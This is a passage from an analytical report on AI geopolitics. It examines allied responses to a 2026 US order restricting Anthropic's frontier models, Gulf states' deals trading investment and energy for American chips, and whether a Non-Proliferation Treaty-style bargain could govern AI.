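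Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the same group of experts that Europe would not be able to build models that compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and the electricity to run them. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought that Europe needed several providers of its own, because companies may stop releasing open weights.

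Röttger is probably right about the next few years, but ordinary contracts would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An agreement would protect access only if the American government were a party to it and cared about losing whatever Europe threatened to withhold. A European model, even a mediocre one, would strengthen Europe's bargaining position, much as Britain's own bomb helped it regain access to American atomic secrets in 1958.

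Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy suggested a more modest aim than self-sufficiency. He defines digital sovereignty as the ability to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. A hospital could meet that standard with a weaker model that it controlled, provided the model was good enough for the hospital's work. Sandra Wachter of Oxford also favoured smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. Her argument depends on the gap staying small, but the gap would grow if one state dominated AI.

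### What governments did by late November

Several policies that look like responses to the order predate it. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and targets €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission has not settled how to pay for it. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. India had already chosen 12 companies to build domestic models, according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) points out that on 11 June, the day before the order, India's technology minister hinted at a change in AI regulation.

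South Korea made the largest new commitment. In early October its science ministry set out a project to build a frontier model. The project includes 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) of public equity investment, which companies must match. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that the aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. The plan did not replace the government's existing competition for homegrown models, which began in June 2025, or South Korea's use of American models.

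Korean officials date this change to April, when Mythos Preview showed how fast the leaders were moving, rather than to the June order. The ministry was already consulting some ten industry experts in May, and the minister floated a smaller figure, 3.5 trillion won, in July, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The order may have made the larger sum easier to defend. The National Assembly still has to approve the money, and more than four fifths of it would buy 10,000 Nvidia chips. South Korea would own the resulting model and could keep running it after a cut-off, a form of AI latency, but it would depend on American export licences for the next batch of chips.

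Britain backed domestic companies on a smaller scale. On 11 November its Sovereign AI fund and a state-owned bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, which designs AI chips. American investors, including Google's sister company CapitalG, also took part, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. On 23 November the fund also invested in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*. The government justified both investments as a way to rely less on foreign technology, though neither company makes a substitute for Fable 5.

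Intelligence agencies made the clearest changes of supplier. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was dropping the American data-analysis company Palantir for a French firm, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart also changed vendors. The German Marshall Fund sees these decisions as part of a move towards homegrown systems for national security data, while businesses continue to use American technology. Agencies rarely replace such a system on a few days' notice, so the order probably did not cause the French decision.

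Other steps were aimed at better access rather than independence. In July the European Commission issued an action plan on cybersecurity and AI to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate models and set up regular channels for secure access to the most advanced ones. Japan's Digital Agency planned to test models from five Japanese companies in its internal government system, partly on a Japanese cloud, according to its *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. That trial may predate the order. In November Japan, South Korea, Britain and India signed the San Francisco Declaration, which ties them more closely to American supply chains.

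In June, politicians talked about escaping dependence on the United States. By November, their governments were spending somewhat more at home, asking for steadier access and signing new agreements with Washington. This is a fairly cautious form of hedging, in Kuik's sense.

### How far the evidence reaches

The order's effect on policy is hard to separate from that of other recent events, and it may be small. The order came two months after a leap in AI capability, and after American tariffs and demands for Greenland had already made Europeans uneasy about relying on American technology. Some public bodies had begun to replace Microsoft and Google before Fable 5 was publicly known.

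The order also seems to have been aimed at Anthropic rather than at US allies. A senior official blamed the company's slow response to safety concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, though a source close to the company disputed this. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were in court. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) treats the order as part of a wider attempt to control the domestic AI industry. Business Standard relays reports that officials also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. None of these accounts suggests that Washington was trying to force concessions from Britain, Japan or the EU.

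| | The order of June 2026 | A hostile cut-off by a dominant state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who loses access | Everyone, including Americans | Foreigners, or a single country |
| How long it lasts | 19 days for Fable 5, longer for foreign users of Mythos 5 | Until the target gives way |
| What ends it | A company's promises about security | Political or economic concessions |
| What users can fall back on | Older Anthropic models, other American developers, Chinese open models | Downloaded weights and whatever the country has built in time |

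The June order shows how allies respond to an unreliable supplier, which is a milder problem than a hostile one. Their response to a hostile cut-off could differ in kind, because governments would have a much stronger motive to resist but far fewer means. Some that hedged in 2026 might give in.

The modest spending since June is also weak evidence that allies would accept a longer cut-off. Access returned before most parliaments could have voted on new money, and a few weeks without Fable 5 did little lasting damage. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage in the short term but push allies to depend on it less over time. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* points out that the administration had been offering to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" in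 AI. The order made that offer less believable. If Iwry is right, the effect should appear in budgets and procurement contracts in 2027 and 2028, especially if Washington withdraws a model again.

Other countries would probably have reacted differently to the same order from Beijing. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and no alliance with it, so it would have had more reason to see a safety measure as coercion. Countries running downloaded Chinese models would have lost nothing immediately.

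## Trading capital, energy and land for access: the Gulf states

Most of the foreign users who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 were ordinary customers with little to withhold in return. The Gulf monarchies have tried to make themselves harder to cut off. They supply money, electricity, building sites and quick permits in exchange for advanced chips, access to American models and a place in American plans for data centres abroad. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, so it is the best available test of whether a country can secure lasting access from a leading state this way.

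### The Emirati deal with Washington

G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, once used Huawei equipment and owned a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It gave up both in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 that year and took a seat on its board. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that reportedly took over the fund that had held G42's Chinese shares, so Abu Dhabi may have kept some of the Chinese ties that G42 gave up.

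The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership when President Trump visited the Emirates in May 2025. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The White House said the Emirates would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as the ones they built at home. According to press reports, the plan would send the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the country.

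The first licences were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a far more powerful chip than the H100. The Emirati ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). G42 had given up its Chinese equipment about two years earlier, and had also agreed to let American officials monitor its chip clusters for improper use.

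The United States opened the Emirates' access to advanced chips much further in July 2026, after the Emirates had helped it in the war with Iran. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies no longer need individual licences for these chips. Approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or obtain a new authorisation. The eight American companies have no such deadline. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the change to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran, so the Emirates probably did not gain this access through money alone.

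The Emirates are also getting access to AI models. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to plan oil production with OpenAI's systems. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC expects to cut the time it takes to prepare plans from months to hours.

### Emirati money in American AI

The Emirates have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in energy and manufacturing as well as AI, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026). That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output, so the total is believable only if it includes borrowed money, partners' money or funds that Abu Dhabi would have invested in America anyway. The commitment that matters most for AI is to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.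 Chip approvals depend on it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

MGX, an investment company that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, puts much of this money into AI. It was one of four founding investors in the American Stargate venture, and it has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department says in the July rule that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

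If American companies came to dominate AI, these shares would gain value as the Emirates lost bargaining power, so MGX could profit even if Washington no longer needed anything from Abu Dhabi. But minority shares don't include the right to use a company's models, and the American government could freeze or tax them. If China dominated instead, the shares might be worth very little.

### What has been planned and what has been delivered

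The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. An opinion article in The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), says that everything beyond this phase "remains on paper". Reports disagree about the cost and the initial capacity. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gives that figure as the cost of all 5 gigawatts, but Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the first gigawatt, which is more plausible at current chip prices. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) expected 500 megawatts by the end of the year, while most other accounts give 200.

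At full load, the one-gigawatt first phase would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025, and the full campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. The Emirates are building a solar and battery project to supply a constant gigawatt from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres.

Saudi Arabia started later. Its sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025, and by September 2026 Humain was selling cloud computing on Nvidia and AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October it expanded its Nvidia order to as much as 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. Humain's target for 2027 is 1.7 gigawatts, about twenty times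 that order. Its first foreign anchor customer, the cloud company Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

Qatar has the newest agreement, its November 2026 chip deal with the Commerce Department. Its sovereign wealth fund also owns shares in Anthropic.

| Project or pledge | Planned or authorised | In place by late 2026 | Source |
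| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | Only the first phase under construction | The National |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of the year | Reuters |
| Chips for G42 | 35,000 GB300s in the 2025 licence; no numerical limit from July 2026 to April 2027 | First batch delivered in May, number not announced | Federal Register; The National |
| Emirati investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | About $1 trillion, including investments older than the pledge | Khaleej Times |
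| Humain | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Cloud service running; 100 MW under construction at one site | EnterpriseAM; TelecomTV |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Agreement too recent for deliveries | US Commerce Department |

### Who has leverage before and after the money is spent

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what later scholars call the obsolescing bargain. A foreign mining company can demand good terms before it invests, because the host country wants its money. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the host can raise taxes or seize the mine. The Gulf states used this leverage against Western oil companies in the 1970s, and Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980.

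On Vernon's account, the Emirates should gain leverage as American companies install chips on their soil. Microsoft alone has committed $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026). But a seized data centre loses value much faster than an oil field. After a seizure, the Emirates would get no replacement chips, and perhaps no frontier models to run on the chips they had. At recent growth rates, the seized chips' share of world computing power would fall to about a tenth of its original level within two years.

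The Emirates also invest heavily in their own data centres, which exposes them to the danger Vernon saw for the mining company. Suppose a country spends $10 billion on buildings and power plants that will be worth $15 billion to it with chips and $2 billion without them. Before spending the money, it would refuse any American conditions that cost it more than $5 billion. Afterwards it would accept conditions costing up to $13 billion, because refusing would leave it with assets worth only $2 billion. Washington can reach money already invested in the United States even more easily.

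The demand that G42 become an American company fits this pattern. It appeared in July 2026, when work on the first 200 megawatts was well advanced. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. G42 might have to register in an American state, put its sensitive work under a separate American board, or sell a majority of its shares. EnterpriseAM and CoinGape both relay a Bloomberg report that G42 has held exploratory talks about a majority sale. Selling would secure chips for the data centres but give American owners control of the company that was supposed to make the Emirates an AI power.

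Washington's terms have become harsher in some ways but not in others. The same rule put the Emirates in a group with America's closest export-control partners, and G42 can apply for renewal without changing its ownership. American companies that have invested in Abu Dhabi also have reason to lobby against a general chip ban. They have less reason to defend G42, since their own approvals will continue if G42's lapses.

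A host can limit this danger by paying in stages. If the Emirates released each part of their American investment only when the matching chips arrived, neither side would have to deliver much before the other did. Humain says it will sign up customers before it builds and use their contracts to attract outside investors, which would leave less Saudi money at risk if chips failed to arrive.

The Gulf states would lose some leverage once the leader had enough electricity at home. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, and developers can wait years for power. In Abu Dhabi, state-backed companies can build faster because they plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. If the United States cleared its queue, it would need Gulf sites mainly for cheap power and for serving nearby customers. It would also need less Gulf money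 if its AI companies became profitable enough to pay for their own expansion.

China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so a dominant China would have little need for Gulf data centres. It would still want oil, ports and diplomatic support, which the Emirates could offer. But their American chips would be a poor basis for a new partnership with Beijing.

### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

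In March 2026 Iran retaliated for American and Israeli air strikes by attacking Amazon's data centres, damaging two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Gupta points out that the facilities served customers with no part in the war. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video in which they named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

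Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates were redesigning the campus. Construction of the first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, missile interceptors, electronic jamming and mountain shelters for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

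Each extra site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Spreading chips across sites matters less for answering users' requests than for training large models, which works best when the chips are close together. The Emirates may therefore remain a good place to run American models but become a less attractive place to train them.

Companies have not pulled out. An Nvidia executive said in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), and Nebius signed its preliminary Saudi agreement the same month. Both have products to sell, so this is better evidence of continuing demand than of safety. Core42, meanwhile, announced $550 million in financing to expand computing in the United States and Europe (Core42, 2026). Those sites are far from Iranian missiles, but the American ones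 are fully under US jurisdiction.

The war raised the cost of hosting data centres in the Gulf. It also improved the Emirates' position in Washington by making their bases and military help more valuable to the United States. That advantage depends on the United States having an enemy in the region.

### Bandwagoning, hedging or a purchase

When the Emirati ambassador announced the first chips, he said, "We are not hedging," and on AI hardware the record mostly supports him. Washington made the Emirates choose between American and Chinese chips, which an ordinary purchase would not have required. They sided with the United States while it was still competing with China for partners, so this was what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit.

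Outside AI hardware, Emirati policy looks much more like hedging. The country joined the BRICS group in 2024, its telephone companies use Huawei equipment, and Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in 2025. The Emirates also develop their own open models, including Falcon, the Arabic model Jais and the reasoning model K2 Think. The first version of K2 Think adapted Alibaba's Qwen, but a 2026 version used a base model that an Abu Dhabi university had trained. These models are well behind the frontier, but Abu Dhabi could keep running them if Washington withdrew access to better ones.

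The Emirates also signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, even though MGX owns shares in companies that such control would restrain. Signing required little of the government, so it is weak evidence of soft balancing. Abu Dhabi's response to the April 2027 deadline will reveal more. If it sold control of G42 to keep its chips, it would give up much of its insurance against the United States. A refusal, especially one followed by talks with Huawei, would suggest that the ambassador had overstated his government's commitment.

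Saudi Arabia has kept more of its options open. Aramco, the state oil company, has run the Chinese model DeepSeek in its own data centre, and an Aramco fund has invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu. Humain has spread its dependence across several Western companies through deals with Microsoft and France's Mistral, but its main chips are still American.

### Which countries could copy the strategy

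To make this kind of deal, a country needs spare capital, power plants that it can build quickly, and Washington's confidence that it will keep chips from China. Qatar and Saudi Arabia have all three, and Kuwait might. Canada has hydropower, land and large pension funds, but its provinces and courts can cause construction delays that Abu Dhabi's planners do not face. Norway has cheap hydropower and a sovereign wealth fund of about $2 trillion, but it keeps the fund's investments separate from foreign policy. Singapore has capital and Washington's trust but very little land or energy.

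The Emirates had other advantages that few countries can copy. They offered military help during a war, and Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and national security. CoinGape notes that companies linked to him have ties to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump. No one has proven that those ties affected export policy.

Brazil has plenty of renewable power but less money to invest abroad, and since November its own companies have needed American licences for advanced chips. Most poor countries cannot afford even to start, since Stargate UAE's first phase costs nearly as much as Senegal produces in a year. Such a country could offer a site and let others pay for it, as Kenya tried in 2024 when Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre running on Kenyan geothermal power. It would then depend on the foreign owners as well as on Washington, with no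 shares or investments of its own to bargain with. If many countries offered sites at once, the leader could choose the cheapest sites and the most obedient hosts, so the strategy would be worth less to countries that adopted it late.

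## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between haves and have-nots

The Emirates bargained alone for access to AI, whereas in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) nearly every country bargained at once with the few that had nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Several proposals for governing AI copy the treaty's central exchange, in which most states renounce the most dangerous use of a technology in return for its peaceful benefits.

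### The terms, article by article

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as reproduced by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify, and a state that first tested a device later cannot.

Under Article II, every member except the five nuclear-weapon states promises not to make nuclear weapons, accept them from anyone or seek help in making them. Article III requires these members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, include inspections and a running account of where the material is. Original members had to start negotiating the terms within 180 days and put them into force within another 18 months. The five nuclear-weapon states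 do not have to open their own plants to these checks.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members must also facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, taking into account the needs of developing areas. The article specifies no quantity, price or supplier. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and provides no inspectors.

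The have-nots accepted duties that others could check within two years, in return for promises from the haves that nobody could measure. The haves can also veto any amendment. A have-not's main protection is Article X, which lets a member leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

### Why most states accepted unequal terms

Many governments wanted to stop their neighbours from building bombs. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Each rival would most like to be the only one armed and fears most being the only one unarmed. Each therefore has a reason to arm whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed than if both did. Inspection helps because it can expose a cheat before the bomb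 is ready, while the neighbour still has time to respond.

That was enough for some countries. In Verdier's account, the superpowers bribed others to join and punished some that stayed out. Alliance protection and American pressure also mattered. West Germany signed in 1969, and Japan waited until 1976 to ratify. Other countries hoped to get reactors and training.

The superpowers still needed the have-nots' consent. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, nobody could force the have-nots to give up the right to build nuclear weapons, or force the haves to disarm. A state that dominated AI might be able to force other states to give up a similar right, and would then have less reason to offer them anything in return.

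### What the studies found

Only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* But countries that don't want the bomb are the most likely to promise not to build it, so this record may be weak evidence of the treaty's own effect.

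Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each government's willingness to accept such obligations from its other treaty commitments, then controlled for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which reviews a table of 13 quantitative studies with varied results, questions whether statistics can settle the matter. Nearly every country has joined, and the few that stayed out are unusual, so good comparisons are scarce. The treaty probably restrains some members, but nobody can say how many.

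Technical aid might have worked against the treaty's purpose. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and advice for everything from cancer treatment to uranium processing. They found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and reprocess reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to request this help, so the aid may be a result of that ambition as well as a cause.

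Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation can hold back a weapons programme. In his main case, Tito's Yugoslavia, cooperation gave scientists contacts and opportunities abroad, which made it harder for the state to direct them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes much of the rarity of proliferation from civil programmes to governments that feared it and intervened. A leading AI state that drew on this research would probably share finished applications freely but guard the knowledge of how to train a frontier model.

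*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union enforced the bargain by colluding to coerce states that failed to join or comply, after newly nuclear allies had become difficult to manage. The paper combines a game-theoretic model with archival history and data on how the superpowers reacted to these states. Coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers could sustain it only because most states complied voluntarily. Collusion also reassured each superpower that the other would not take advantage of its restraint. On this account, the treaty substantially reduced proliferation.

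In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the superpowers changed course mainly because the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength, which made war far more dangerous for both. He adds that Moscow worried most about a West German bomb. In the same forum, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether one superpower could bear the burden of enforcement alone.

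The 1990s suggest that a single dominant state could get others to renounce nuclear weapons, at least for a while. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland) argues that the end of the Cold War strengthened the pressure against proliferation, because holdouts could no longer use one superpower to evade the other. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, France and China joined in 1992, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. North Korea still built a bomb. A single AI leader might likewise enforce renunciation more easily than two rivals could, though not against every country.

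### The promise to disarm

The original treaty ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. Indonesia and several other developing countries wanted renewable 25-year terms, which would have given the have-nots a regular chance to ask what the haves had done. In May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a vote. Alongside the extension, they set a target of 1996 for a treaty banning all nuclear tests and called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban opened for signature on time but has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

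Nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now. Most of the reduction came from American and Russian cuts as the Cold War ended, so Article VI accounts for only part of it. But BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states are now modernising their forces and several are adding to them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, the NPT's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, partly because members could not agree on wording about Iran.

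According to Scheinman (2021), some diplomats think that progress on disarmament affects whether other states pursue the bomb or accept tighter rules, while others doubt it. The have-nots' behaviour mostly supports the doubters, since they have complained for decades but stayed in the treaty. In 2017, 122 of them adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment notes that states under an ally's nuclear protection sided with their protectors, some uncomfortably. Japan and much of Europe might be just as reluctant to press Washington to limit itself if the United States dominated AI.

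### The promise of technology, and Tarapur

The superpowers first shared nuclear technology because they were rivals. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) recounts how both abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and helped allies such as France and China, before working together to create the IAEA. Eliza Gheorghe of Bilkent University argues that competition among suppliers produced a free market that played a key role in India's nuclear programme. By the 1970s this trade looked like a dangerous route to the bomb, and the superpowers set out to close it.

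Two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, show what this meant for a customer. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply them with enriched uranium for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other enriched fuel in them. In May 1974 India, which had never signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a different reactor, supplied by Canada. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales.

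In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept inspection of all its nuclear plants. India refused, arguing that a new American law could not alter its existing fuel agreement with the United States. President Carter approved further fuel shipments in 1980 over the objections of American regulators, and the Senate let them proceed by a two-vote margin. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, which it did until the agreement ran out in 1993. China supplied fuel from 1995, and Russia did so from 2001 despite American protests. Indian engineers also worked on a substitute fuel containing plutonium, in case every supplier refused.

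By 2005 the United States wanted India as a partner, partly because of China's rise. In September 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule requiring full inspection. India promised to separate its civil and military programmes, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to testing. India kept its weapons and still did not sign the NPT.

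India kept its reactors running because whenever one country stopped supplying fuel, another took over. It could not have done so if the United States had been the only country able to make the fuel. The exemption was also awkward for countries that had given up nuclear weapons, because it gave India, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, the civil nuclear trade that was supposed to be their reward.

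Many developing countries regard the Suppliers Group as a cartel that narrows their rights under Article IV. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes repeated American efforts to limit the spread of plants that can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, including a "Gold Standard" agreement under which a buyer gives up such plants altogether. The Emirates accepted those terms in 2009, but few others have. American officials prefer to point to technical assistance, which Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, presented to an IAEA conference as a benefit of the treaty for the developing world.

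### Whether the bargain could work for AI

The NPT depends on a workable distinction between civil and military technology. Power reactors normally run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons use about 90 per cent. Frontier AI models have no equivalent dividing line, because the skill that let Mythos find flaws for a bank's defenders would serve an attacker equally well. The June order shows that Washington had little trust in the safeguards meant to separate the two uses. A country can also prosper without nuclear weapons, whereas giving up frontier AI might mean giving up much of its future growth.

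Nuclear material is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. AI chips are the nearest counterpart, since few factories make them and a large cluster is hard to hide. But smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without anything going missing from an inventory. Enforcement is easier for chips in one respect, because a country cut off from new ones falls behind within a few years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia.

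Inspecting a data centre is harder than counting the chips inside it, because inspectors would have to learn what the chips had been computing without seeing commercial or military secrets. Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control, but only if governments first developed secure ways to check hardware and built at least a partial inspection system. He was more optimistic about verifying AI that needs thousands of specialised chips than about verifying smaller models.

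A nuclear test shows that a state has crossed the threshold. For AI, the usual substitute is the amount of computing used in training, which goes out of date. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁵ just over two years later. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to block the same capability, so a have-not that signed a permanent renunciation would give up more ordinary research every year.

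The nuclear bargain always had more than one supplier. Russia kept selling reactors even after the Soviet collapse, and *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* argues that American predominance pushed Russia to compete harder for influence through nuclear exports. A dominant AI state could enforce the have-nots' side of the bargain more easily than the United States could in the 1990s, and the have-nots would have no other supplier, such as France, to turn to if that state stopped supplying them.

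### Proposals for an AI treaty

The closest copy of the nuclear bargain is *Chips for Peace* (2024), a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that joined, and keep chips from states that might undercut the rules. States would therefore gain by joining and lose by staying out, much as in Verdier's mix of bribes and threats. The proposal has the same weakness that Tarapur exposed, which is that the states promising to share would also control supply.

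The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and move most AI chips into monitored data centres. The United States and China would lead the agreement and accept the same limits as everyone else. Have-nots would probably find this much fairer than the NPT. But a state close to dominance would have to give up its lead, and one that was already dominant would have little reason to sign.

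Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear safeguards, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the IAEA may be a poor template for AI, because its work centres on nuclear material and AI has no close equivalent. Supporters of the IAEA model answer that chips are a close enough equivalent for the largest systems. They are probably right for now, though gains in efficiency weaken their case.

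Both sides say less about why a have-not would want a similar treaty on AI. Under the NPT, Egypt benefited if Libya stayed without nuclear weapons, but few governments fear that a neighbour will build a frontier model. Many would instead fear the leading state, whose position the treaty would leave intact. Misuse is the exception, because if criminals or terrorists anywhere could use a stolen or open model to attack hospitals or make a pathogen, every country would benefit from controls in all the others.

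### What third countries would accept from one dominant state

Most third countries would probably accept narrow limits on dangerous uses, and inspection of the largest data centres, as long as their neighbours did too, because most of them could not build what they would be renouncing. South Korea, France and India would ask for much more. India's experience with the treaty suggests that holding out can eventually bring better terms, but this takes time and requires other suppliers, and countries might have neither if one state dominated AI.

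Middle powers and developing countries have good reason to distrust a promise that the leading AI state will limit itself later. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not produced disarmament in 56 years, and the have-nots gave up their best chance to demand it when they agreed to make the treaty permanent. In an AI treaty, they should insist on a fixed term and make renewal depend on what the leader has done. Promises of supply are only a little safer. The US Congress overrode the Tarapur agreement to supply India with nuclear fuel when it had 15 years left to run. That strengthens the case for taking chips and model weights up front.

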